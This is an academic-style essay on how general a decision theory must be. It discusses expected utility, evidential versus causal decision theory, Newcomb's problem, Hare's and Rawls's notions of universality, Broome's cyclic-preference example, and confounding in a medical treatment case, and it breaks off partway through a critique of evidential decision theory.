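# Generality in decision theory and reference to the particular situation

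## Decision problems, decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Decision theory is the study of rational choice, or what an agent with certain beliefs and values should do when several acts are open to it. Economists have often used it to describe or predict what people do. Philosophers have mostly used it to work out what people ought to do, and for that purpose they want it to be general. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) says the main question is which criteria an agent's preferences should meet "in any generic circumstances". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* goes a little further and says decision theory should address all possible decision problems, including unrealistic ones.

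Each agent chooses at a particular time and in circumstances that may include facts true of no other choice. A theory that ignored all of these facts could give no advice. The problem of generality in decision theory is to determine which of them a theory may use, and how, without becoming a list of verdicts on separate cases.

### Decision problems

A decision problem includes the acts available to an agent and the states of the world that affect the result but are outside the agent's control. Each combination of an act and a state yields an outcome. The problem also includes a probability for each state, which measures how confident the agent is that it obtains, and a numerical utility for each outcome, which measures how much the agent wants it.

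The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates this with someone who is about to go for a long walk and wonders whether to bring an umbrella.

| | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry, encumbered: 5 | dry, encumbered: 5 | 5 |
| Leave the umbrella | wet: 0 | dry, free: 10 | 4 |

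The last column comes from multiplying each utility by the probability of its state and adding the results across each row. Leaving the umbrella scores 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4 and taking it scores 5 whatever the weather, so the walker should take it. If the chance of rain fell below one half, the walker should leave it.

The table omits the walker's name, the town and the date because anything that mattered about them is already reflected in the numbers. The sizes of the utilities matter as well as their order. Suppose a second walker ranks the three outcomes in the same order but minds getting wet less, with utilities of 2 for wet, 4 for dry and encumbered, and 8 for dry and free. For this walker, leaving the umbrella scores 4.4 and taking it scores 4. Two people in the same physical situation can therefore face different decision problems, and by following the same rule, one may take an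 umbrella while the other leaves it behind.

It is harder to decide how much detail such a table should include. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, reports a test proposed by the philosopher James Joyce, on which a description is incomplete if the agent would strictly prefer an outcome with some further circumstance to the same outcome without it. The test makes tables very large, and it could also prevent a theory from constraining choice. Someone who prefers *b* to *a*, *c* to *b*, and *a* to *c* has circular preferences, which standard theories forbid. But this person can reply that "*a* when the alternative is *b*" and "*a* when the alternative is *c*" are separate outcomes, so the preferences are not circular. If that reply is always available, the ban on circular preferences forbids nothing. Thoma explains that John Broome's remedy is to add requirements of indifference, which say that for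 some pairs of outcomes a rational agent may not prefer one to the other, however finely the table separates them. So a theory can stop constraining choice, with no change to its rule, merely because people describe the problems in too particular a way.

### Criterion and procedure

A decision theory is a rule that takes a decision problem and returns the acts that rationality permits in it. Usually there is one such act, but there are several when acts tie. The rule used in the umbrella table, "choose an act with the highest expected utility", is a decision theory.

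A rule of this kind is a criterion. It determines whether a choice was rational, but not how the agent arrived at it. A decision procedure is the process or algorithm an agent actually uses to choose. Thoma makes nearly the same distinction between the normative and action-guiding uses of expected utility theory, and she points out that a theory could be good for one and bad for the other. If most people are poor at working out expected utilities, they may do better with simple rules of thumb. A walker who takes an umbrella whenever the sky is grey can satisfy the criterion on every walk without calculating anything.

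The distinction matters for generality because a decision procedure can be adequate even if it covers only some choices. The grey-sky rule is meant for walks, so it is not defective just because it cannot help someone choose a pension. A criterion of rational choice, however, would be incomplete if it did not apply to pensions.

### Evidential and causal expected utility

Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect the weather, so one probability for each column was enough in that example, but often it isn't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article on causal decision theory describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass the exam or fail it, so he had better not study. He overlooks the fact that studying raises the probability of passing. He needs the probability of passing *if he studies*, and decision theorists disagree about what that "if" means.

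Evidential decision theory (EDT), which Richard Jeffrey developed, reads it as ordinary conditional probability. For an act A and states S, the quantity to maximise is

EU(A) = Σ P(S | A) × U(A and S), where P(S | A) = P(S and A) / P(A).

The agent supposes that it performs A, treats this as news, and works out how good an outcome it should then expect.

Causal decision theory (CDT) replaces this with a probability that tracks what the act would bring about. Robert Stalnaker suggested using the probability of the conditional "if A were performed, S would obtain", and Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed the idea. David Lewis built causation into the states instead:

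EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A and K).

Each K is a dependency hypothesis, a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and do not depend causally on its present acts. One K for the student is "I would pass if I studied and fail if I didn't". The weight P(K) is not conditional on A, because the agent's act does not affect which hypothesis is true. These versions of CDT agree wherever their background assumptions hold.

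EDT and CDT both recommend that the student study, and both give the umbrella figures above. They can disagree when an act is evidence of a state that it does not cause. Gardner's *Scientific American* column *Reflections on Newcomb's problem* includes an example by the philosopher Robert Nozick. A man knows that his father is either S or T. S died young of an inherited disease, and the gene for it also produces a leaning towards scholarship; T did not have the gene. The man would somewhat prefer graduate school to professional baseball. He reasons that choosing graduate school would show that he probably has the gene, so he picks baseball to avoid the disease. Nozick thought this "perfectly wild", since the identity of the man's father was settled decades ago. Some defenders of EDT deny that it recommends baseball here, because a man who already knows how much scholarship attracts him may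 learn nothing more from his choice about whether he has the gene.

### Newcomb's problem

Nozick's example was meant to clarify a stranger case, which the physicist William Newcomb devised and Nozick published in 1969. An agent faces two boxes, a transparent one that holds $1,000 and an opaque one that holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take the opaque box alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor has already forecast the choice, and put the million in the opaque box only if it predicted one-boxing. The agent knows all this, and also knows that the predictor is right 90% of the time.

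| | Predictor forecast one-boxing | Predictor forecast two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box alone | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Schmidtz and Wright (2008), in *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory*, work out the evidential figures, with dollars standing in for utility:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000.
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000.

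On EDT the agent should take one box, and by a wide margin.

A CDT agent reasons that the predictor has already finished, so nothing the agent does now will change what is in the opaque box. The probability *x* that the box contains the million is the same for both acts. One-boxing is worth *x* × $1,000,000. Two-boxing is worth *x* × $1,001,000 + (1 − *x*) × $1,000, which simplifies to *x* × $1,000,000 + $1,000. So two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of *x*. The comparison doesn't need probabilities, since the lower row of the table has the larger payoff in each column. Decision theorists therefore say that two-boxing *dominates* one-boxing.

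The phrase "right 90% of the time" is ambiguous in a way that matters for EDT. EDT calculates expected value from the probability of the forecast given the act. The natural reading may be the reverse, the probability of the act given the forecast, and Schmidtz and Wright credit Isaac Levi with proving that the second probability does not determine the first. If the predictor expects 10 of 100 people to one-box and the other 90 to two-box, and 90% of each kind of forecast come true, then nine of the 10 one-box, and so do nine of the 90. Only half of these 18 one-boxers find a million, so the expected value of one-boxing drops to $500,000. The standard version of the problem stipulates that the 90% is the probability of a correct forecast given either act.

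With that stipulation, the exact accuracy hardly matters. In Gardner's column, Nozick discussed letters from readers, many of whom had calculated that one-boxing has the higher expected payoff once the predictor's accuracy exceeds 0.5005. The accuracy makes no difference to CDT's recommendation, as long as the agent is sure that its choice doesn't influence the contents.

The choice of columns, however, does matter. If they are labelled "the predictor is right" and "the predictor is wrong", one-boxing pays $1,000,000 or nothing, two-boxing pays $1,000 or $1,001,000, and neither row is better in both columns. Weighting the columns at 0.9 and 0.1 again gives $900,000 and $101,000, but the calculation now appears to treat the states as independent of the act. A causal theorist will reject these columns. If the million is already in the box, taking one box makes the forecast right and taking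 both makes it wrong, so the predictor's success on this occasion is partly up to the agent and isn't a state in the required sense.

Schmidtz and Wright argue that before anyone can apply a decision theory, somebody has to divide the world into states and judge what causes what. The formulas don't do this, so they conclude that we have no all-purpose algorithm for decisions. They imagine the opaque box on a distant stage, with thumping noises underneath and a predictor who moonlights as a magician. An agent there would be foolish to trust the assurance that its choice doesn't change what is in the box.

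This seems too strong as an argument about causal uncertainty, because Lewis's formula already accounts for such doubts. Suppose the agent gives probability *r* to the hypothesis that a trapdoor will deliver the million if and only if it takes one box, and the remaining probability to the hypothesis that the contents will stay as they are. One-boxing then has the higher *causal* expected value whenever *r* is above 0.001, so an agent that always follows CDT can still take one box from the magician. Their point about drawing up the table still holds, because the agent has to do this before applying any formula and can get it wrong.

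Newcomb's problem has never produced a consensus. Of the first 148 letters that *Scientific American* received from readers who tried to resolve it, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured two. Professional philosophers lean slightly towards two boxes. The encyclopedia article *Newcomb's problem* reports that 39.0% favoured two boxes and 31.2% favoured one in a 2020 survey. One-boxers mainly argue that people who choose as they do end up richer. Causal theorists usually accept this but answer that the problem rewards irrationality.

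The difference between criterion and procedure softens the dispute somewhat. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a causal theorist can agree that someone who expects to meet the predictor should cultivate a disposition to one-box, because the disposition will influence the prediction. By the causal criterion, it is then right to acquire a procedure even though the act it produces, once the boxes are on the table, is wrong by the same criterion. Many causal theorists accept this because their claim is about the act, given the agent's current circumstances.

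### Three candidate rules

Suppose someone finds CDT convincing everywhere except here, and can't accept walking away from a probable million. At least three rules are then available:

1. CDT: in every decision problem, choose an act with the highest causal expected utility.
2. CDT, except that in Newcomb's problem one takes only the opaque box.
3. A table that lists a permitted act for every decision problem, with no formula behind it.

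All three are decision theories by the definition above, because each returns an act for any decision problem. They therefore have the same coverage, and all three can be stated without mentioning a particular person or date. They may even give the same answer about the umbrella. Still, most people would hesitate over the second rule, which looks like a patch, and even more over the third. Which of the three is a general theory of rational choice, and on what grounds could anyone deny that the others are?

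## What "any given situation" can mean

CDT, CDT with an exception for Newcomb's problem, and a bare table of permitted acts all return an answer in any given situation. Whether this makes them all general depends on which of two ways one reads "any given situation".

A geometry textbook gives a formula for the area of any given triangle. Here the triangle is a variable. The formula comes first, and it has to work for whatever triangle a reader picks. But "given" can also mean that something is already in place. An engineer who designs a bridge for a given valley starts with that valley's rock and winds and looks for a design that works there. The design doesn't have to work in any other valley.

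Let s stand for a situation, D for a decision rule and D(s) for the act that D returns in s. The readings are then:

- The single-rule reading: there is one rule D such that, for every s, D(s) is best in s.
- The case-by-case reading: for every s, some act is best in s.

Logicians call words like "every" and "some" quantifiers, and the difference here comes from their order. Similarly, a building can have a key for every lock without having one key that opens them all.

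The case-by-case reading is a very weak requirement on a theory, since it doesn't mention a rule. It is hardly stronger if we add that, for every situation, there must be some rule that returns the best act *there*. If it is best to take an umbrella on a wet morning and leave it at home on a dry one, "always take an umbrella" meets the requirement for the wet morning and "never take an umbrella" meets it for the dry one. Every situation has a perfect rule of this kind, so doing best in one situation is very weak evidence that a rule is the right theory. One-boxers can point out that people who choose as they do end up richer in Newcomb's problem, but they still need a rule that also covers umbrellas and exams.

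### A table of best acts

If every situation has a best act, then the single-rule reading is also true, because a decision rule may return different acts in different situations. The rule can be a table that lists each situation beside every act that is best in it. This table is a decision rule because it assigns acts to situations, and it returns only best acts. The similar inference from every lock having a key to the building having a master key is invalid, because a master key must open every lock, whereas the table can list different acts for different situations.

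This construction always lists the best act for s, provided that the payoffs in s don't depend on the agent's rule. If someone in s rewards the agent only for breaking its own rule, then writing an act into the table can stop that act from being the best one.

Whoever fills in the table needs a standard for "best", and causal and evidential theorists will fill in the row for Newcomb's problem differently. If a causal theorist fills in every row by calculating causal expected utilities, the table will give the same acts as CDT in every decision problem. If a decision theory were only an assignment of acts to problems, CDT and this table would be the same theory, and neither could be more general. So anyone who thinks the table is a poor substitute for CDT must want a decision theory to do more than give the correct act for each problem.

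They might be asking for a finite statement. The chance of rain can be any number *p* between 0 and 1, so a table for the walker deciding about an umbrella already needs infinitely many rows. Expected utility theory covers all of them in one line. Taking the umbrella scores 5 and leaving it scores 10 × (1 − *p*), so the walker should take it whenever *p* is above one half. No human being could learn the table. Hare (1978) remarks in *Moral Conflicts*, a lecture on ethics, that people can't learn a principle beyond some degree of complexity, even as knowledge they can't put into words.

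Length can't be the only problem with tables, because some are short. Blackjack players can carry a small card that lists the best play for each combination of their own hand and the dealer's visible card. The card doesn't explain why a player with sixteen should draw another card when the dealer shows a ten but not when the dealer shows a six. If the casino changes what the dealer must do, some entries may become wrong, and the card doesn't show which ones. The calculation used to make the card can show both why the plays differ and which entries need to change.

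Does a general theory have to explain its verdicts? The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* describes a similar argument about ethics, that an act can be right only through its relation to some principle, so a good judge has to know the principles and see how they bear on the case at hand. Moral particularists doubt that morality needs principles. A particularist about rational choice could reply that each row of the table already explains its verdict by giving the chance of rain and the nuisance of carrying an umbrella. That seems incomplete, because the row for a 0.6 chance of rain doesn't show why the verdict reverses at 0.4, whereas the expected utility formula does.

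The table might also lack guidance on unlisted cases. Buchak (2009), reviewing José Luis Bermúdez's book *Decision Theory and Rationality*, discusses the view that utility only measures preference and that an agent's choices reveal its preferences. Bermúdez objects that such a theory can't restrict what the agent does in novel situations. Whatever the agent chooses next becomes part of the record. The theory is like a table that somebody fills in after each choice, so it never contains a mistake but can't help anyone decide what to do.

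A rule can be short, cover every new case, and still be worthless. One example is "Choose the act whose description comes first in the alphabet", which is worthless because alphabetical order has no bearing on whether an act is good. Explanation therefore seems to be the most important of these demands. A rule that explains its verdicts also tends to give guidance, since the features that explain one verdict can recur in other situations. CDT with an exception for Newcomb's problem is also short and covers new cases, so if something is wrong with it, the problem is probably in what it can explain.

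### Universal rules and general rules

In moral philosophy, Hare distinguishes universality from generality, which people often confuse. A principle is *universal* in his sense if it applies to everything of some kind and contains no singular terms, which are names and other expressions that refer to a particular individual. A principle is *general* to the extent that it is unspecific. "Take an umbrella when rain is likely" is universal and fairly general. "Take an umbrella when the chance of rain is between 0.6 and 0.7, the walk will last over two hours and your coat leaks" is much more specific but equally universal.

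Hare uses the case of a man who has promised his children a picnic on the river to show why someone might need very specific principles. An old friend then arrives from Australia for the afternoon and wants to see the Oxford colleges. Simple principles about promises and friends conflict, and neither settles which should give way. Hare proposes that we imagine a complete description of the situation, including the available acts and their consequences, but leaving out every reference to an individual. This description would fit any precisely similar situation, real or merely possible, so a verdict on one would apply to all. Hare therefore isn't troubled by the slogan that no two situations are ever exactly alike, since a rule can be universal even if only one actual case ever falls under it.

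A decision problem omits names in much the same way. Every row in the table of best acts is therefore universal, even though each is as specific as a rule can be, so what the table lacks must be something other than universality.

Hare does argue against relying on such specific rules alone. Situations don't repeat in every detail, so people need fairly simple principles that carry over from old cases to new ones. Without them, we would be like a driver who has forgotten how to drive and has to work out at each moment what to do with the wheel and the brake. He applies this to prudential and technical decisions as well as moral ones. But his argument is about decision procedures, which people have to learn and use under pressure. It gives no reason to think a *criterion* of rational choice must be unspecific.

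Bennett points out in *Moral Argument* that it is easy to find counterexamples to a universal principle that condemns every act of some briefly described kind. Expected utility theory largely avoids the trade-off between brevity and detail, because its rule is short but the probabilities and utilities people put into it can reflect any feature of the case that matters to them.

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) uses the same words differently. He requires principles of justice to be "general", meaning that one can state them without proper names or "rigged definite descriptions". A definite description picks out one thing by its features, as "the tallest person in the room" does. It is rigged when someone chooses those features to pick out an individual whom the rule may not name.

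| | No names of individuals | Unspecific | Holds for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hare's word | universal | general | |
| Rawls's word | general | | universal in application |

The rule "maximise expected utility, except that Ann may follow her hunches" contains a name, so it fails both Hare's test and Rawls's. If we replace "Ann" with "a left-handed beekeeper who has three brothers and a scar on the right knee", the rule becomes universal in Hare's sense, although it is still about Ann if nobody else fits the description. Rawls's phrase is meant to cover descriptions like this one.

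A description isn't rigged just because only one individual fits it, though. Rawls discusses John Locke's principle that anyone created by another person must obey their creator's commands. On Locke's view, this singles out God, but Rawls still counts the principle as perfectly general. The difference seems to be that having created someone is supposed to be the *reason* they owe obedience, whereas keeping bees has nothing to do with the reliability of hunches. If Ann's hunches are reliable, the relevant feature is their reliability, so anyone with equally reliable hunches should rely on them just as much. Expected utility theory already allows this through the agent's probabilities.

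So the ban on rigged descriptions works for rules of choice, but only with a judgement about which features are relevant. Rawls gives no test for this. He says deep philosophical difficulties stand in the way of a satisfactory account of general properties, and he is content to go by what seems reasonable.

His ban carries over to decision theory better than his reasons for it do. Principles of justice must serve as a society's permanent public charter, so people in any generation have to be able to understand them without knowing about particular individuals. A theory of rational choice applies equally to a castaway, who has no society to share a charter with. Decision theory can exclude names for a simpler reason, as the umbrella table did with the walker's name, because the probabilities and utilities already reflect anything that matters about the individuals named.

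Rawls also excludes any principle that would defeat itself if everyone acted on it. This would be a strange requirement for a theory of rational choice. When depositors hear that their bank may fail, each may have good reason to withdraw, even though the bank will fail if they all do. The outcome is bad for everyone, but that doesn't by itself show that any depositor chose irrationally.

General egoism, which lets each person do whatever best advances their own aims, passes Rawls's test for names, but he rejects it because it doesn't rank people's conflicting claims. Expected utility theory has a similar form, since it has each agent use their own utilities, but it isn't meant to rank different people's claims. Hare's requirement on moral judgements is stronger still, because a verdict must be acceptable to someone who imagines being in the position of each person involved. Decision theory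 requires only that anyone with the same decision problem get the same verdict, and the other people involved usually have different problems because their utilities differ.

Finally, an agent may value particular individuals. A father may care far more about Ruth than about any other child, but the rule he applies, "choose an act with the highest expected utility", still contains no names. The ban restricts only the rule, not what people may include in the descriptions they apply it to.

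### How much detail a description may include

In *Rational Powers in Action II*, the philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum imagines someone who claims to prefer apples to pears and, when challenged, says that the preference is for *fresh* apples. The same person might still prefer a succulent pear to a dry, low-quality fresh apple. Tenenbaum thinks that however much detail one adds to such a preference, somebody can find an instance that reverses it.

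John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) gives an example of where this can lead. Maurice prefers visiting Rome to mountaineering because mountaineering frightens him, and he prefers staying at home to visiting Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home when he could have gone to the mountains would be cowardly. His preferences form a cycle, so they violate transitivity, the axiom that anyone who prefers *a* to *b* and *b* to *c* must prefer *a* to *c*.

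Maurice can reply that he is comparing four outcomes, because staying home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering but not when it is Rome. He ranks them, from best to worst, as home when Rome was on offer, Rome, mountaineering, and home when mountaineering was on offer. This ranking is consistent, and it implies that he prefers home when Rome was on offer to mountaineering. But he can never face a choice between those two, because mountaineering would then be on offer and staying home would be the cowardly outcome. So no choice he makes could show that he lacks this preference.

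His reply sounds reasonable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, Broome himself holds that if the context of a choice affects how the agent sees an option, the description of the option should reflect this. The trouble is that the same method works for any pattern of choices whatsoever. Attach the rejected alternative to every outcome:

| Choice | Outcome with utility 1 | Outcome with utility 0 |
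|---|---|---|
| Home or Rome | home when Rome was on offer | Rome when home was on offer |
| Rome or mountaineering | Rome when mountaineering was on offer | mountaineering when Rome was on offer |
| Mountaineering or home | mountaineering when home was on offer | home when mountaineering was on offer |

Each outcome occurs in only one row, so assigning 1 to whatever Maurice chooses and 0 to whatever he rejects never produces a conflict. If he had chosen differently in any row, swapping that row's two numbers would make him consistent again. With *n* options there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and twice as many outcomes, and the same method works.

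Allowing unlimited detail also blocks the money pump, a well-known argument for transitivity described in the same encyclopedia article. Suppose Maurice has booked a mountaineering trip. He should be willing to exchange it for Rome, then exchange Rome for staying at home, and then pay a small fee to go mountaineering after all. He is back where he began, minus the fee. But if detail is unlimited, "mountaineering after turning down home" is a different outcome from his original trip, and nothing shows that he is worse off.

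Consistency axioms let us infer from what someone prefers in two situations what they may prefer in a third. When each outcome occurs in only one situation, we can no longer make these inferences, and a theory with a universal rule becomes another table that people fill in after the fact.

Counting outcomes as different only if they differ in fact, and not merely in wording, would stop this in some cases but not in Maurice's. Buchak describes an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens 600 people. People tend to prefer saving 200 for certain to a one-third chance of saving all 600. When the same programmes are put in terms of deaths, they tend to prefer the gamble to the certain loss of 400 lives. The restriction deals with this case, since "200 people are saved" and "400 lives are lost" describe the same result. Maurice's outcomes would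 still count as different, because staying at home after turning down the mountains really is a different course of events from staying at home after turning down Rome.

Broome's remedy therefore appeals to reasons. His requirements of indifference forbid preferring one outcome to another unless a difference between them justifies it. In another version, outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Under either version, Maurice is consistent if avoiding cowardice can justify a preference, and irrational if it can't.

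The main objection is that this is circular. As Buchak explains, Bermúdez argues that nobody can apply Broome's principle without already knowing which preferences are rational, which a theory of rational preference was supposed to establish. The remedy also creates a problem for followers of David Hume. Broome's essay *Can a Humean be moderate?* (2009, first published in 1993) describes Humeans as believing that no preference can be irrational. Moderate Humeans add that some *patterns* of preferences are irrational. Broome argues that they can't maintain this position, because they can't rule out any pattern without also calling certain single preferences irrational, such as a preference between outcomes that don't relevantly differ.

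In 1996 the philosopher James Dreier suggested that a Humean might ask Maurice himself whether he cares which alternative he turned down. If he does, his preferences are in order, but if he simply never noticed that they ran in a circle, they aren't. This test relies on the agent's own concerns, so it needs no outside standard of reasonable preference. It also puts anyone who sincerely cares about enough differences beyond criticism.

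Buchak offers another answer to the circularity objection. Perhaps someone who describes a decision problem badly has made a mistake, but not the kind that decision theory assesses. This answer seems more promising to me, though it limits what the theory can claim. Decision theory would then cover any decision problem that someone supplies, and we would need a separate account, which may not be very systematic, of whether the problem correctly describes the situation.

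### Problems in which no act is permitted

Requiring decision theory to address all possible decision problems is a strong demand. Rawls similarly asks that a theory of justice be able to order all the claims that can arise, but he adds in parentheses "or that are likely to in practice". Under that weaker standard, a decision theory would not have to address many of the stranger problems in the literature.

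Expected utility theory may give no answer even in ordinary problems. It normally assumes *completeness*, the axiom that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent. The encyclopedia's *Decision Theory* questions whether an agent must be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. Many philosophers hold that rationality constrains the judgements people make but doesn't require them to have a judgement about everything. Most decision theorists, following Jeffrey, ask instead that preferences be *coherently extendible*, meaning that someone could fill in the gaps without violating transitivity or any other requirement of rationality.

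A decision theory can still apply when an agent's preferences have gaps. For example, the rule "an act is permitted unless the agent prefers another available act" permits either programme, literacy or longevity, without implying that they are equally good. The rule has a drawback when choices follow one another. Someone who can make three people literate may exchange this for two people reaching sixty, and then exchange that for making only two people literate. If the agent can't compare literacy with longevity in either exchange, the rule permits both steps, and together they leave the agent with something plainly worse than the starting point.

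The same rule also forbids every option if Maurice faces all three holidays at once and we keep to three outcomes, because whichever holiday he picks, he prefers another. Hare considers the moral version of this predicament and rejects the view that in some situations whatever one does is wrong. He compares someone whose principles lead there to a rat in an insoluble maze, and says that person should look for a better account of the predicament. A defender of the rule can blame Maurice's preferences, because the impasse would not arise if they were transitive.

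That defence isn't always available. Suppose an agent may name any whole number and will receive that much utility. Its preferences are consistent, but for every number there is a larger one, so the rule "choose an act with the highest expected utility" permits no act. A theorist could permit any act that is good enough, which requires a new rule and a standard for "enough". Or the theorist could restrict the theory to problems with finitely many acts, where a highest expected utility exists as long as each act has an expected utility.

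A restriction like that makes the theory less complete, but completeness is easy to achieve. The rule "every act is permitted" covers all decision problems and never forbids every act. Rawls makes a similar observation about trial by combat, which orders claims, since some people win and others lose, but does so by force and not by anything relevant to justice. If a theory gives no verdict on some class of problems, it matters whether there is a reason to leave them out. The maximising rule presupposes a maximum, so there is a reason to leave out problems that have none. A causal theorist who left out Newcomb's problem would need a different reason, because both acts there have a well-defined causal expected utility.

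## Statistics about other people and facts about one's own case

Expected utility theory takes probabilities as given. In medicine, these often come from records of other patients, and the decision-maker must judge how far those records apply to the present case. Some critics of evidential decision theory (EDT) argue that the theory has no means of making this judgement, so its defenders make it themselves, one situation at a time. If the critics are right, EDT is less general than its formula suggests.

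In one example, doctors give HAART (highly active antiretroviral therapy), a combination of drugs for HIV, mainly to patients who are already very sick. The drugs help, but these patients still die more often than the healthier patients who don't take them. Anyone who compared only the death rates would withhold a treatment that saves lives.

Suppose a disease affects 1,000 people, of whom 500 are sicker and 500 are healthier. Doctors have treated most of the sicker patients and few of the healthier ones.

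| | Treated | Untreated |
|---|---|---|
| Sick | 400 people, 40% die | 100 people, 60% die |
| Healthier | 100 people, 5% die | 400 people, 10% die |
| Everyone | 500 people, 33% die | 500 people, 20% die |

The drug reduces deaths among both the sick and the healthy. But 165 of the 500 treated people die and only 100 of the 500 untreated, because 80% of the treated are sick and only 20% of the untreated are. Health is a *confounder* here, a factor that influences both the act and the outcome and so makes their correlation a misleading measure of the act's effect.

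A statistician can *adjust* for health by calculating what the death rate would be if everyone received the drug and if nobody did. Half of the 1,000 people are sick, so treating everyone would give a rate of 0.5 × 40% + 0.5 × 5% = 22.5%, and treating nobody would give 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%.

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced a notation for this. P(death | treated) is the death rate among people who happened to receive the drug. P(death | do(treated)) is the probability of death if someone intervenes to give the drug, regardless of what would otherwise have settled the matter. Pearl draws causal claims as a graph with arrows from causes to effects, and an intervention deletes every arrow that points to the treatment. With h for health, the formulas are:

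P(death | treated) = Σ P(h | treated) × P(death | treated, h)

P(death | do(treated)) = Σ P(h) × P(death | treated, h)

The two formulas differ only in how much weight they give to the sick and the healthier. The formula with "do" holds only if health is the only confounder and the drug doesn't change which group a person is in.

CDT evaluates acts by "do" probabilities. EDT uses ordinary conditional probabilities, so critics conclude that an agent who follows it must compare 33% with 20% and refuse the drug.

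### What EDT advises a new patient

Suppose a new patient can decide whether to take the drug. She cares only about surviving, and she accepts that the drug works as well for her as for other people in the same state of health. EDT's advice depends on what she knows about herself.

| What she knows | Chance of death if she takes it | Chance of death if she refuses | EDT's advice |
|---|---|---|---|
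| She is sick | 40% | 60% | take it |
| She is healthier | 5% | 10% | take it |
| Not her health, but that her choice is linked to it as treatment was in the records | 33% | 20% | refuse |
| Not her health, but that her choice doesn't depend on it | 22.5% | 35% | take it |

If she knows her health, she learns nothing more about it by taking the drug. She then compares two numbers in a single row of the records, and EDT agrees with CDT.

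If she doesn't know whether she is sick, it matters whether her choice would be a sign of her health. In the records, doctors' decisions were a sign of their patients' health because the doctors had examined them. It is harder to see how her own decision could depend on something she is unaware of, but the disease might make people anxious without their noticing, and anxious people might be more willing to take drugs. If this link is as strong as the one in the records, she should think she is 80% likely to be sick if she takes the drug and 20% likely if she refuses, and according to EDT she should refuse.

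But she may have good reason to think there is no link, for example if she has no symptoms and is going to decide by this very calculation. The probability that she is sick is then 50% whichever act she supposes, so ordinary conditional probabilities give the adjusted figures, 22.5% and 35%, without using "do".

She doesn't need to be certain of this either. If taking the drug raised the probability that she is sick to 50 + *d* per cent and refusing lowered it to 50 − *d* per cent, EDT would advise taking it whenever *d* was below about 15. In the records *d* is 30, so the advice changes if the link is less than about half as strong in her own case.

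The patient who does accept the full link faces a further problem. Suppose a doctor offers her a free test that will reveal her health before she decides, and agreeing to the test isn't a sign of anything. She knows she will take the drug whatever the result, so taking the test gives her a 22.5% chance of death. If she skips the test and refuses the drug, her chance of death looks lower, at 20%. Under EDT, she should therefore decline the test, and even accept a small extra risk to avoid it.

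David Lewis had this sort of behaviour in mind when he accused EDT of an ostrich's policy of "managing the news", as *Egan and Agents* recounts. His example was Newcomb's problem. Isaacs and Levinstein (2024), in *Evidential Decision Theory and the Ostrich*, think he was right about EDT but chose the wrong case, because other theories that aren't open to the charge in the same way also take one box. The declined test seems clearer, since the patient turns down free information that she would act on. But it depends on her having those conditional probabilities, and a defender of EDT can ask why she should have them.

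### The HAART example in two stages

Critics pose a harder version of the HAART example, with two stages of treatment. Researchers assign the first dose at random and then measure each patient's vital signs. A doctor decides on the second dose by applying a known rule to these measurements. The patient's underlying health, which nobody records, affects both the vital signs and survival. The critics supply unlimited records of doses, vital signs and deaths, along with the correct causal graph, and ask how EDT would treat the next patient.

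Comparing patients who had both doses with patients who had neither gives the wrong answer, because doctors gave the second dose to people who looked ill. Adjusting for vital signs in the ordinary way doesn't work either. The first dose helps partly by improving vital signs, and comparing patients with equal vital signs leaves out that benefit. Also, someone with poor vital signs despite the first dose is probably frailer than someone with equally poor signs who never had it, so the comparison makes the dose look worse than it is.

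The solution that epidemiologists use is called the g-formula. Let a₀ and a₁ stand for the decisions about the first and second doses, and l for the vital signs:

P(death | do(a₀), do(a₁)) = Σ P(l | a₀) × P(death | a₀, l, a₁)

The weights P(l | a₀) reflect how often each reading follows the chosen first dose, so the formula accounts for the dose's effect on the vital signs.

A defender of EDT can reach the same result by treating the two doses as two decisions. When the agent chooses the second dose, it knows the first dose and the vital signs, so it holds these fixed and compares P(death | a₀, l, a₁) for each a₁. Since the doctors in the records chose the second dose using only this information, the patient's hidden health no longer confounds the comparison. When the agent chooses the first dose, it hasn't seen the vital signs, so it averages the probability of death over the readings that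 could follow, predicting which second dose it will choose after each one. That average is the right-hand side of the g-formula, with a₁ set to whatever the agent would choose on seeing l.

The defender's general claim is that in this particular situation, given what the agent observes, its act and the patient's survival have no common cause. It follows that

P(outcome | act, observations) = P(outcome | do(act), observations).

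EDT uses the left side and CDT the right, so they agree. On this view, the critic's comparison went wrong because it concerned something nobody can choose. The raw records give the death rate among patients whose doctors gave them the drug *because* of how ill they looked. An agent can choose to give this patient the drug, but it can't choose to have been a doctor who gave it for that reason.

Critics find this answer evasive because "common cause" is a causal notion, and EDT's definition contains no causal notions. They think that if the defender has to look at the causal graph to discover which conditional probability to use, then the defender is using CDT to get the result and only putting it into EDT's formula afterward.

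### The demand for an algorithm

The critics' argument can be set out in six steps:

1. A decision theory must be an algorithm that somebody can write down and anyone can apply to any decision problem to get an act.
2. EDT's only input is a joint distribution, which gives the probability of each combination of values of the observed variables.
3. Different causal structures can produce the same joint distribution and yet call for different acts.
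4. EDT must therefore return the same act for both structures, and so be wrong about one of them.
5. Defenders avoid the error by judging that nothing confounds act and outcome in this situation. The judgement is about causes, it comes from a human being, and it isn't part of the algorithm.
6. So EDT either gives wrong answers or is no longer EDT.

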